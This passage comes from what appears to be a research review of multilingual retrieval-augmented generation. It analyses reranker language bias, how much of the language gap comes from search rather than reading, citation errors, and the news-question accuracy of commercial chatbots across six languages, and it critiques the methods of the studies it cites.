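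Lawrie and colleagues describe a query about euthanasia, which their encoder split into "eu", "thana" and "sia". The query had too little context for the system to match these pieces to the equivalent words in other languages. Names may be similarly hard to match. A name in Thai script shares no characters with the same name in Latin script, so the encoder can match them only if it has learned that both refer to the same person. That is probably less likely for tail entities, whose names appear in few texts in any language.

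Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAMAR* that when several passages contain the same information, a reranker should put the one in the query's language first, because models tend to answer better from it. *MLAIRE* (2026) makes a similar case. Hong and colleagues gave 13 existing rerankers the same passage in 12 languages and checked which version each ranked first. A reranker from the BGE family ranked the query-language version first about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B and only 33% for the larger Qwen3-Reranker-4B.

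English had no general advantage in this test, where the content was identical across languages. Some rerankers did not favor English even for English queries. For these queries, Jina-reranker-v3 put the English version first only 27% of the time and the Chinese version first 16% of the time.

### Thirteen languages, 50 candidates and five places

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured how ranking across languages affects the final answer. They used about 2,700 questions from MKQA, a set of English Google searches translated into other languages. They asked each question in 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai.

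The system searched the Wikipedia editions in all 13 languages together. BGE-M3 fetched 50 candidate passages, and either the BGE reranker or Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B reduced them to five. Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B then wrote the answer.

The score is the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that also appear in the model's answer. For example, "Maïwenn" contains five such sequences, beginning with "Maï" and "aïw". The method gives partial credit for near matches and does not penalize extra words. But a correct name in the wrong script scores zero. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct answers, and comparing them between languages is risky.

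The top five passages came disproportionately from English and the query's language, but the paper gives two figures for the size of this bias. Its introduction reports that these languages supplied more than 70% of the top five with the BGE reranker, averaged over the 13 query languages. Its results section says they supplied around 60% of "candidate documents". Both figures seem to describe the top five, since the results section is discussing a chart of those passages, although "candidate documents" could mean the original 50.

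The paper also reports an average entropy of 2.03, which may be evidence for the lower figure. Entropy here measures how evenly the top five passages are spread over the languages. If it was calculated with natural logarithms, it could not exceed about 1.82 with 70% of passages in two languages, but it could reach 2.05 with 60%. With base-2 logarithms, either figure would be possible.

### A large gap between ordinary and oracle selection

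To find out whether better passages were available, Wang and colleagues grouped the 50 candidates by language. For each language, the reranker chose up to five passages and the model wrote an answer from them. The oracle score is the best score among these answers. Unlike with the oracle evidence defined earlier, nobody checked in advance that the passages were right. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with the BGE reranker.

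| Question language | Ordinary ranking | Oracle selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 79.3 | 9.2 |
| German | 62.8 | 76.5 | 13.7 |
| Finnish | 58.1 | 73.4 | 15.3 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 68.0 | 16.1 |
| Arabic | 32.7 | 53.6 | 20.9 |
| Thai | 26.4 | 44.1 | 17.7 |
| Korean | 25.5 | 41.0 | 15.5 |
| Chinese | 21.7 | 33.8 | 12.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 48.9 | 63.6 | 14.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same average gap, with scores of 46.7 and 61.3. The best answers came from passages in many languages, not mainly from English or the query's language. Wang and colleagues conclude that the retriever had found the necessary evidence and that the reranker's language bias kept it from the model.

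The gap is more than twice as large for Arabic as for English, but Arabic had much more room to improve. In both languages, oracle selection recovered about 31% of the points that ordinary ranking had missed. The larger Arabic gap is therefore not good evidence that ranking was worse for Arabic.

Wang and colleagues also compared the average reranker score of the top five passages with the score of the resulting answer. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.20, so reranker scores accounted for at most 4% of the variation in answer quality. However, the correlations were calculated across different questions. Even a reranker that ordered every question's passages perfectly could show a weak correlation, because some questions are easy for the model whatever passages it is given. A better test would compare several sets of passages for the same question.

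### What happened with *The Fifth Element*

The paper illustrates the problem with the question "Who plays the blue lady in The Fifth Element?" The blue lady is an alien opera singer played by Maïwenn. The reranker's top five passages were all about the film, and four named its star, Milla Jovovich, whom the model gave as its answer. A German passage that named Maïwenn as the singer ranked only tenth among the 50 candidates. When the model received the top five German passages, including that one, it answered correctly.

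Wang and colleagues describe the top five as uninformative passages in the query's language, but the five they list are in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese. A preference for one or two languages doesn't explain that result.

Duplication explains it better, since the Spanish, English and Italian passages are all introductions to the article about the film and give much the same information. A collection in 13 languages can contain 13 such introductions, each a good match for the film's title, and a reranker that scores them separately doesn't filter out the repeats. The German passage ranked second among the German candidates, so at least eight of the nine passages ahead of it in the joint ranking were in other languages.

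The problem in this case was that the top five included no good passage. Those passages were also distracting, but four of the five German passages named Jovovich too, and the model still found the right answer in the fifth.

### How much of the gap comes from ranking

Some of the 14.7 points probably come from luck. The model gets one attempt under ordinary ranking, but under the oracle it gets one attempt per language and the best answer is kept. If none of the passages helped and each attempt had a 10% chance of a lucky guess, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but the partial credit in the scoring adds to it. Wang and colleagues could have measured the effect of luck by dividing the 50 passages into random groups and again keeping the best answer.

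The same team's LAURA reranker, trained to favor passages that had led to good answers in any language, recovered little of the gap, raising average scores by only 1 to 2 points. The rest of the gap may have been luck, or the training may have been inadequate. Nobody has yet shown that better ranking can close the full gap.

These rerankers have other weaknesses besides language. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a test collection for multilingual search, finds that several popular rerankers, including Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, failed to improve a strong initial ranking even in English.

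Three features of the design also limit what it shows about lower-resource languages:

- The questions began as English searches. They reflect what English speakers wanted to know, so their answers are more likely to be in English Wikipedia than the answers to questions first asked in Thai would be.
- Few, if any, of the 13 languages are truly lower-resource. Thai and Finnish have much less web text than English, but far more than Yoruba, for example.
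- Passages were 100 words long in most languages but only 100 characters long in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. A Thai passage therefore contained much less text than a German one and was less likely to include the answer.

The experiment also has no run without retrieval, so although it shows that ranking might be improved, it does not show whether retrieval with the existing ranking raised or lowered the scores in any language.

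### Does English rank highly because the answers are there?

A system may return mostly English passages because it is biased toward English or because the best evidence is in English. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, tried to measure language preference separately from the quality of the evidence. They translated retrieved passages into a chosen language, ranked them again for the same query and recorded how far they rose. A passage that moves from fifth place to second, for example, gains three of a possible four places. Their score is the total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain, with any fall counted as zero.

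Passages rose more in BGE-M3's ranking when translated into English than when translated into the query's own language. For French queries, translation into English scored 47.2 and translation into French scored 43.2. For Korean queries, English scored 43.5 and Korean 41.2. Other combinations of languages scored about 33 to 39. Park and Lee attribute the preference for English to the large amount of English in the training data.

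Since falls count as zero, even a random reordering produces a positive score. The expected score for n translated passages in random order is (n + 1)/(3n), or 34 for 50 passages. Scores of 33 to 39 are therefore close to chance, and only English and the query's own language clearly stand out.

In later work on the same questions, Park and colleagues argue that most of the preference for English reflects where the evidence is. For 73% of the questions, the page labeled as containing the answer was in English Wikipedia. The Arabic, German, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese editions each had the labeled page for no more than 1.4%. The labels come from a dataset built on English Wikipedia, so they probably miss many pages in other languages that also contain the answer, such as the German page on *The Fifth Element*. Even so, a system with no language bias would often choose English passages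 for these questions.

The team then used a regression to remove the influence of such factors from Park and Lee's scores. They report that the preference for English largely disappears, leaving a preference for the query's language. In their table of corrected scores, however, the query's own language ranks first for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries, but English still ranks first for French, Italian and Spanish ones. The regression may also remove too much, because one of its factors is how often the retriever returns passages in each language, and that frequency partly results from the preference the team wanted to measure.

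Their retrieval results also conflict with the conclusion that the reranker was the main obstacle, because some evidence apparently never reached it. Using BGE-M3, as Wang and colleagues did, they found a labeled page among the top 50 candidates for only 13% to 22% of questions in six languages other than English. Translating the questions into English raised this to between 24% and 28%. Missing labels make all these figures too low, but don't readily explain why translation helped.

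### Evidence split evenly between Arabic and English

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, avoided the problem of unevenly distributed evidence by building a collection in which English had no more of the answers than Arabic. They took two government websites from the United Arab Emirates, one on legislation and one on travel, that publish each document in both languages. For each document they kept one version at random, then generated questions about it in a randomly chosen language.

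The system fetched 20 passages, reranked them, and kept five. Qwen2.5-14B then wrote the answer. The table shows the results for about 1,600 legal questions with two retrievers. "Found" means that the top 20 included a passage with the answer.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3: found | BGE-M3: correct | Multilingual-E5: found | Multilingual-E5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
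| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

When the question and document were in the same language, Arabic did as well as English. Results were worst for English questions about Arabic documents, so this ranking problem most affected English speakers who needed Arabic evidence. With BGE-M3, Arabic speakers who needed English evidence were not affected.

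The researchers then limited the retriever's search to the language of the right document. Its success became nearly identical for all four combinations. The retriever could therefore match an English question to an Arabic passage quite well, but it failed when it had to rank Arabic passages against English ones. Taking ten passages from each language, without knowing which language the right document was in, also removed much of the loss.

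This is stronger evidence of a ranking fault than the oracle gap in *All Languages Matter*, because the documents were evenly split and the improvement in finding passages did not depend on choosing the best of several answers. But it comes from only two languages and two websites, and Arabic has far more text and training data than most languages.

Search failures explain only part of the loss on English questions about Arabic documents. Across all the legal questions, when BGE-M3 found a good passage, the reranker kept one 89% of the time, and the model then answered correctly 79% of the time. At those rates, a 56% success rate in search should produce about 44% correct answers, including a few from questions where search failed, but the actual figure was 30%. Either the reranker also ranked Arabic passages lower, or the model used them less well when the question was in English.

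### The break-even rule in a lower-resource language

Results in *The Cross-Lingual Cost* also illustrate the break-even rule. Without retrieval, the model answered 27% of the legal questions correctly. When the top 20 passages contained no answer, it got only 9% to 10% right. Assuming those questions were no harder than the rest, the model kept about 36% of its correct answers when given bad passages, close to the 32% for GPT-3 on PopQA.

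With BGE-M3, a good passage reached the model for about 73% of the questions (0.82 × 0.89). If accuracy is 79% with a good passage and 10% without one, the rule predicts an overall accuracy of 0.73 × 0.79 + 0.27 × 0.10, or 60%. For Multilingual-E5, the same calculation gives 50%. Both predictions match the measured accuracy. Most of the ten-point difference comes from how often a good passage reached the model.

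Consider a hypothetical lower-resource language in which a model answers 30% of questions correctly without retrieval (k = 0.3) and 85% when given a good passage (g = 0.85). With a bad passage, it still correctly answers half of the questions it could answer without retrieval (s = 0.5). These three values stay fixed while the ranking varies.

| Chance that the passage is good (r) | Calculation | Accuracy with retrieval | Change |
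|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.085 + 0.135 | 22% | −8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.255 + 0.105 | 36% | +6 points |
| 0.6 | 0.510 + 0.060 | 57% | +27 points |

Every row uses the same model. Better ranking alone turns a loss of 8 points into a gain of 6, if the collection contains enough good passages.

Solving the rule for r gives the ranking quality at which retrieval starts to help:

**r > k(1 − s) / (g − ks)**

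For retrieval to help in the invented language, r must exceed about 0.21. If the same model answered 70% of English questions correctly without retrieval, r in English would have to exceed 0.70. When a model knows a language poorly, retrieval does harm only if ranking is very poor, as with the weaker models on PopQA.

The Arabic and English results suggest that this can happen, but only in the worst cases. For the legal questions as a whole, the measured values put the threshold at about 0.25, well below the 0.73 that BGE-M3 achieved. English questions about Arabic documents may be an exception. With Multilingual-E5, accuracy on these was 22%, compared with 27% on all the legal questions without retrieval. The loss is uncertain because the two figures cover different sets of questions and each has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. On the travel questions, even the weakest combination with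 Multilingual-E5 scored 38%, about the same as the 37% without retrieval.

Retrieval in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba could fall further below the threshold, because retrievers for these languages have less training data and their Wikipedia editions contain fewer answers. But the model would also answer fewer questions correctly without retrieval in those languages, which lowers the threshold. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to ask the same questions with and without retrieval in each language and record how often the retriever supplied a good passage.

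## Tests that separate finding the evidence from reading it

A system that answers worse in one language than in another may have failed to find the evidence, or may have found it and used it badly. In the break-even rule, a search failure lowers r, the chance that a good passage reaches the model, while a reading failure lowers g, the model's accuracy once it has that passage. To separate the two, researchers skip the search and give the model oracle evidence. This sets r to 1, so any remaining loss comes from reading. Reading here means everything the model does after the evidence arrives, including combining facts, ignoring distracting passages and answering in the language the user expects.

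### English questions with translated evidence

The most detailed comparison uses the collection from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests search agents with 830 hard English questions and 100,195 documents. One question asks for a publication on culinary traditions and science with three co-authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal. The agent must follow several clues to reach the answer, a work on the science of bread. On average, human annotators verified about six documents per question as evidence, and the researchers added 76 distractors, which they found by searching for parts of the question.

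Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, turned this into Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus. They kept the questions in English and had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence into 11 languages, with all the evidence for a given question in one language. Each language received 69 or 70 questions, and another 70 questions kept their English evidence. The team tested four agents and five retrievers, though not in every combination. These are the results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, generally the strongest retriever:

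| Agent | Search, English evidence | Search, translated evidence | Oracle, English evidence | Oracle, translated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 11.9% | 90.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 42.3% | not tested | not tested |

Every agent lost more than 20 points when the evidence was translated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 22 points even though it searched more often, about 35 times per question instead of 29. Some retrievers found very little of the translated evidence. With Multilingual-E5, which Goworek and colleagues had found to favor the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 does, the agents found only 4% to 7% of it.

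With oracle evidence, translation lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 12.8 points, but this doesn't mean that reading errors caused more than half of the 21-point loss with search. The agent could misread only evidence it had found, and it seldom found enough.

Suppose that search delivers sufficient evidence for a share f of the questions, and that the agent then reads it as well as it reads oracle evidence. Ignoring answers from memory:

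**accuracy with search = f × accuracy with oracle evidence**

For GPT-OSS-20B, f was about 36% with English evidence (32.9/90.4) and 15% with translated evidence (11.9/77.6). If only reading had become worse, accuracy would have fallen from 32.9% to about 28.2%, a loss of 4.7 points compared with the actual loss of 21. By the same calculation, worse reading accounts for 3.8 of the 22.9 points that GPT-OSS-120B lost and 1.9 of the 20.6 that Qwen3.6-35B lost. Reading therefore accounts for roughly 9% to 22% of the loss, and search for the rest.

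The shares for reading are probably too low, because the formula treats the two steps as independent. An agent that misreads a Yoruba page may search for the wrong person next, and the formula counts that as a search failure. Agents that search also have to pick the evidence out from distractors, which is harder than reading oracle evidence alone.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest agent, had no oracle run, so the calculation can't be done for it. The share of evidence it found fell from 72.8% to 53.8%, a relative drop of 26%, while its accuracy fell by 35%. This suggests that search was a large part of its problem too.

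### Lower-resource languages in the same test

Lu and colleagues counted Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu as low-resource. The results for Qwen3.6-35B include the following:

| Language of the evidence | Accuracy with search | Evidence found | Accuracy with oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9% | 49.2% | 92.9% |
| French | 26.1% | 35.2% | 97.1% |
| Japanese | 4.3% | 12.3% | 73.9% |
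| Swahili | 17.4% | 23.7% | 89.9% |
| Yoruba | 7.2% | 15.4% | 94.2% |
| Zulu | 4.3% | 12.4% | 78.3% |
| Average of 7 translated high-resource languages | 18.4% | 28.5% | 89.7% |
| Average of 4 low-resource languages | 10.9% | 18.0% | 87.3% |

With search, scores in the low-resource languages were 7.5 points lower than in the others, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 points. With oracle evidence, the gap was 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that the penalty for low-resource languages arises mainly before the evidence reaches the model.

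That conclusion fits Qwen3.6-35B better than it fits GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest agent. GPT-OSS-20B's oracle scores, averaged in the same way, are 80.0% for the high-resource languages and 69.9% for the low-resource ones, a reading gap of 10 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap is about 4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger agent, still scored lower on the low-resource languages when it had to search, averaging 28.6% compared with 45.9% on the high-resource ones.

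Japanese doesn't fit the resource explanation. It has far more web text than Zulu, but Qwen3.6-35B answered only 3 of 69 questions correctly in each language when it had to search. All three agents that took the oracle test also scored lowest in Japanese. One possible cause is that the translation prompt included an instruction to translate proper nouns. Foreign names in Japanese are usually spelled by sound in Japanese script, so an agent must reconstruct the English spelling to search in English. That can't explain the Zulu result, since Zulu uses the Latin alphabet.

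Another possibility is that the questions assigned to Japanese were harder. Each language had different questions, so comparisons between individual languages are weak. Three right answers out of 69 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 12%. French evidence outscored English evidence in the oracle test, but this is more likely to be noise than a real advantage. The researchers also ran each combination only once.

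Machine translation errors probably had little effect on the oracle results. Bilingual experts rated the accuracy of 200 translated documents per language, and the averages ranged from 4.1 out of 5 for Zulu to 4.9 for Portuguese. Yoruba also scored 4.1, but Qwen3.6-35B answered 94% of the questions when given Yoruba oracle evidence, so the translations must have kept most of the necessary facts. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026), which tested agents on other machine-translated tasks, estimated that translation errors affected at least 6.4% of cases. However, a translation that keeps every fact can still make a document harder to find, especially if it changes the names.

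### The distractors stayed in English

Lu and colleagues translated only the evidence, so about 95,000 other documents in the collection stayed in English. Their analysis of citation errors confirms this, because in it they describe agents citing English distractors. An English question therefore had to match a Zulu document better than it matched dozens of English documents on the same topic.

Any retriever that favors documents in the query's language will rank those distractors too high, as happened with English questions about the Arabic government documents. Part of the search loss here probably comes from the same ranking fault rather than from an inability to match English with Zulu. Translating the distractors as well would show how much.

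The design also assumes that the user asks in English and that the evidence exists only in another language, but a Zulu speaker would ask in Zulu. In an additional oracle test, Lu and colleagues also put the instructions and question into the language of the evidence. Accuracy fell further, from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, although they had expected the models to do better without having to switch languages. Compared with an all-English test, the two models lost 19 and 15 points even though they had all the evidence. Reading losses could therefore be larger for people who don't ask in English than the main results suggest.

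### Evidence scattered across languages on the live web

*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in newer models that searched Google. Its 200 tasks have clues that lead through names available only in certain languages. To identify the town of Čelinac, for example, an agent must find a church through its French name and a person through their Serbian name. Ten models attempted every task in Chinese, English and a language connected with one of the clues. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%.

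The researchers assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong, when they could identify one:

| Where the run failed | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|
| The agent never searched or opened pages in all the languages it needed | 65.7% |
| It reached the languages but lost the trail of evidence | 32.3% |
| It failed after strong evidence for the answer had appeared | 1.9% |

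Only 5.8% of the failures involved an agent that stayed in the prompt's language or got stuck in English. More often, the agent switched to an unhelpful language or stopped after trying only some of the right ones.

The 1.9% is a minimum for reading failures, because a run counts in that row only if the agent had already reached every language and found every link in the chain. If an agent misread a page early and followed the wrong clue, its run falls in another row. Agents also saw web pages as summaries written by another model, so a detail missing from a summary would look like a failure to find the evidence. The team also removed any task that a set of single-language test searches could solve, which makes search failures more likely than they would be for ordinary questions.

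### Understanding a passage and answering in the right language

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested reading without search. They gave four small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) a passage that contained the answer, either in the language of the question or in another one. The test covered 48 languages across three datasets.

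The table averages the four models. A right answer in the wrong language counts as correct.

| Passages supplied | Short answers (MKQA) | Multiple choice (Global-MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 49.2% |
| One good passage in the question's language | 67.4% | 56.2% |
| One good passage in another language | 64.8% | 55.9% |
| The same, plus three distractors in the question's language | 47.4% | 52.9% |
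| The same, plus three distractors in other languages | 49.1% | 53.3% |

On short answers, a good passage added 26.5 points when it was in the question's language and 23.9 when it was in another language, about a tenth less. Three distractors removed much more, 66% to 73% of the remaining benefit. The distractors' language made little difference, though those in the question's language were usually slightly more harmful, by an average of 1.7 points on short answers.

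But when the answer also had to be in the user's language, all four models did clearly better with a passage in that language on XQuAD, a dataset that provides the same passage in 12 languages. A notable share of the answers lost with passages in other languages were correct but written in the passage's language, even though the prompt named the language to use. *MLAIRE* reports the same two problems, lower accuracy and more answers in the wrong language, for Qwen2.5-7B with English passages. Qi and colleagues manually checked the remaining gap and found that many answers used a synonym or a different spelling of a name, which their strict matching marked as wrong. They conclude that these models understand foreign passages well and that the main obstacle is writing the answer in the right language.

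The multiple-choice results support this, because a model that only has to choose a letter doesn't have to write in any language. But they are weaker support than they look, because even a good passage in the question's language raised scores by only 7 points, which left little room for a reading loss to show. The choices were also in the question's language, which may help a model work out what to look for.

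The same data show that reading across languages matters for lower-resource languages. For 88% of the Khmer questions in MKQA and 91% of the Yoruba questions in Global-MMLU, the researchers found passages containing the answer only in other languages. A search limited to the user's language would have found no answer to most of the Khmer and Yoruba questions, however well it ranked the results.

### When the answer must be pieced together

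*XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion with harder questions. Each question required facts from two news articles published between June and November 2024. One question is whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics. Both won on July 27, so the model has to combine a German report with an English one to find out which came first.

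GPT-4o answered only 6.3% of a set of English questions correctly from memory, so nearly all its later success came from the articles. Given only the two right articles, it answered 75.4% correctly. Adding six distracting articles lowered that by 13 points, to 62.4%. Asking the same questions in German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, with all the articles still in English, lowered it by about 7 more points, to an average of 55.5%. Some of this second drop occurred because GPT-4o sometimes answered in English, which this test counts as wrong. Mistral-large did so more often, and its accuracy fell from 43.3% in English to 18.9% in Arabic.

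In another set of questions, half the articles were in the user's language and half in English. Liu and colleagues changed this material into English one part at a time and measured GPT-4o's accuracy after each change:

| Material in English | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the articles that were already in English | 57.6% |
| The question and expected answer as well | 58.3% |
| The right articles as well | 61.2% |
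| Everything | 61.6% |

The largest gain came from translating the right articles, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning across languages rather than writing in another language. The evidence for this is weak, because the whole gap is 4 points and the largest gain corresponds to about 35 of 1,200 answers. In the Spanish set, accuracy fell by more than 3 points when the question changed to English, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

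Both conclusions may be right for their own tasks. Qi and colleagues asked models to pick out an answer that one passage stated directly, while Liu and colleagues asked for a conclusion that neither article contained. Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, which also requires several documents, likewise shows a reading loss when only the evidence is in a foreign language.

Weak models can fail at reading evidence even without distractors or multiple steps. *ORBIT* (2026) tested how well small vision-language models check claims against evidence they are given. It reports that Gemma 4 judged 48.1% of English claims correctly with English evidence, but only 37.1% with Welsh evidence and 35.3% with Tigrinya evidence, close to random guessing. These results show that poor reading can remove nearly all the benefit of good evidence, though they may not apply to stronger systems because the models tested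 also did poorly in English.

### When none of the passages contains the answer

A system also has to recognize when a search has failed. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, a dataset that tests this in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions and judged up to ten Wikipedia passages for each. In one part of the dataset, every passage for a question is irrelevant, and in the other, at least one is relevant. The model has to reply either that the answer is present or that it doesn't know, so the test measures whether it recognizes useful evidence but not whether it gives a true answer.

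The results were last updated in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. When every passage was irrelevant, Llama 2 and Orca-2 models said the answer was present more than 80% of the time on average. GPT-4 did so 35.5% of the time and Mixtral 17.4%. When an answer was present, two of the cautious models, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, failed to recognize it more than 40% of the time.

False claims that an answer was present were rarest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest that these languages have small Wikipedias, so the retrieved passages are often obviously irrelevant and easy to reject. That would fit the earlier finding that weak search returns less distracting passages. But the results for Mistral-7B point to another explanation:

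| Mistral-7B | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said the answer was present when it was not | 42.8% | 14.8% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Failed to recognize an answer that was present | 8.0% | 57.6% | 50.0% | 25.5% |

Mistral-7B answered "I don't know" more often in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, whether or not the supplied text contained the answer. With the two parts of the test weighted equally, its accuracy was about 75% in English and 63% to 64% in Swahili and Yoruba. Its lower rate of false claims in those two languages therefore did not reflect better reading.

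Prompt wording also had a large effect. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt raised Mistral-7B's average rate of false claims from 40.0% to 55.9% and cut its rate of missed answers from 25.5% to 10.3%. Asking for an explanation reduced false claims and increased missed answers.

In a later test, small models refused too often. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports that when an irrelevant English paragraph came first, Mistral-7B declined to answer 86.0% of questions, Llama 3.1 8B 80.6% and Qwen2.5-3B 99.8%. The paper suggests that the models treated the task as reading comprehension and declined because the paragraph lacked the answer. NoMIRACL's passages looked more useful because they came from a search for the question. In the break-even rule, refusing and answering wrongly both lower s, the chance that a correct memory survives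 a bad passage, although a refusal doesn't mislead the user.

### Which source gets the citation

Language can also affect which document a model cites. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested this with English questions that ask for long explanations, such as how fingerprint unlocking works on a phone. They had OpenAI's o3 write answers with citations and kept 792 statements that other models judged to be supported by the cited document. They then gave six open models the documents and a statement cut off just before its citation number. They changed only the language of the document the model should cite.

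| Language of the right document | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.6% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| French | 48.4% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| Bengali | 41.3% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 30.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

All six models chose the right document most often when it was in English. The penalty for other languages was largest when the right document was in the middle of the input. But for questions in other languages, 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language were most accurate when the right document was in the question's language and the others were in English.

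Ki and colleagues tested whether a document's language can outweigh its relevance by giving each model one relevant and one irrelevant document for each of 231 English questions. The models cited the relevant document less often when it was translated into another language, and more often when the irrelevant one was translated instead. Models therefore sometimes cite an irrelevant English source over a relevant foreign one.

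The paper describes this as a preference, but poor understanding would produce similar results. A model that reads Swahili badly can't tell that a Swahili document supports the statement, and a Swahili distractor won't mislead it. The statements in the main test were also in English and came from English documents, so translating the right document removed any shared wording. Ki and colleagues found that similarity between the question and the document could not fully explain the effect, but similarity between the statement and the document is a different measure.

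The models in this test received a finished statement and only had to find its source, so a wrong citation doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. But readers use citations to check answers, and this error would send them to a page that doesn't support the claim. In Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, failed searches were the more common cause of such errors. In 66% of the cases where GPT-OSS-120B cited only documents without the answer, its searches had returned no document with the answer.

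### How the studies divide the language gap

The studies measure different losses, so their figures can't be added together or averaged.

| Study | Loss from search | Loss from reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | About 78% to 91% of the drop with translated evidence | About 9% to 22%, for three agents |
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 98% of classified failures | At least 2% |
| Qi and colleagues | Not measured | About a tenth of a good passage's benefit on short answers, and more if the answer must be in the user's language |
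| Liu and colleagues (*XRAG*) | Not measured | 7 points for GPT-4o with English articles, 4 with mixed ones |
| Ki and colleagues | Not measured | 12 to 38 points of citation accuracy for Swahili |

NoMIRACL is not included because it has no comparison that separates losses in finding evidence from losses in reading it. Its passages differ between languages, so a model's score depends on the retriever as well as on how well the model reads.

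The two studies with working search agents both find that search is the larger problem, but both use questions that are unusually hard to search for. On a simple question with one easily found page, search would fail less often and reading would account for more of any remaining gap. The ranking experiments with Arabic and English documents also found that search caused much of the loss. They used a simpler system and direct questions, so the result is less likely to come only from hard-to-search questions.

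Researchers disagree more about what goes wrong in reading. Qi and colleagues blame writing in the user's language, while Liu and colleagues blame combining facts across languages. Oracle tests by Lu and colleagues give each view some support. Foreign-language evidence lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points when the question and answer stayed in English. Putting the question and instructions into the foreign language as well lowered the two GPT-OSS models' accuracy by another 5 to 6 points, even though the scoring accepted answers in either language. That additional loss can't come from answering in the wrong language, so these models must also have understood the task or reasoned less well in the foreign language.

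## Observation of deployed chatbots in several languages

Oracle tests suggest that search causes most of the loss when the evidence is in another language, but those tests used research systems and unusually hard questions. Suzgun and colleagues instead asked commercial models about ordinary news, with search tools provided by the models' developers.

### Six chatbots and six BBC services

Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, the team collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services: US & Canada (English), Afrique (French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own journalists and does not translate an English feed. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day, written in the language of the articles. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur. All six models answered each day's questions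 at about the same time, and a correct answer counted regardless of its source.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 82.0% |
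| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| **Average** | **91.3%** | **88.9%** | **89.2%** | **89.9%** | **90.0%** | **79.3%** |

Average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of English. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were slightly more accurate in Arabic and Russian than in English. These systems therefore had no general weakness outside English, at least in languages with a large news press.

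Hindi was 12 points below English, and all six models did worst in Hindi. They all answered the same Hindi questions, which may have been harder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Search added less in Hindi

Turning search off helps show whether errors come from hard questions or poor search. Without search, accuracy on the English questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. GPT-5 lost the least (31 points) and Grok 4 the most (46 points). Although the events happened after the models were trained, the scores without search are high because guessing alone yields 20% and many questions concerned new developments in stories already covered in their training data.

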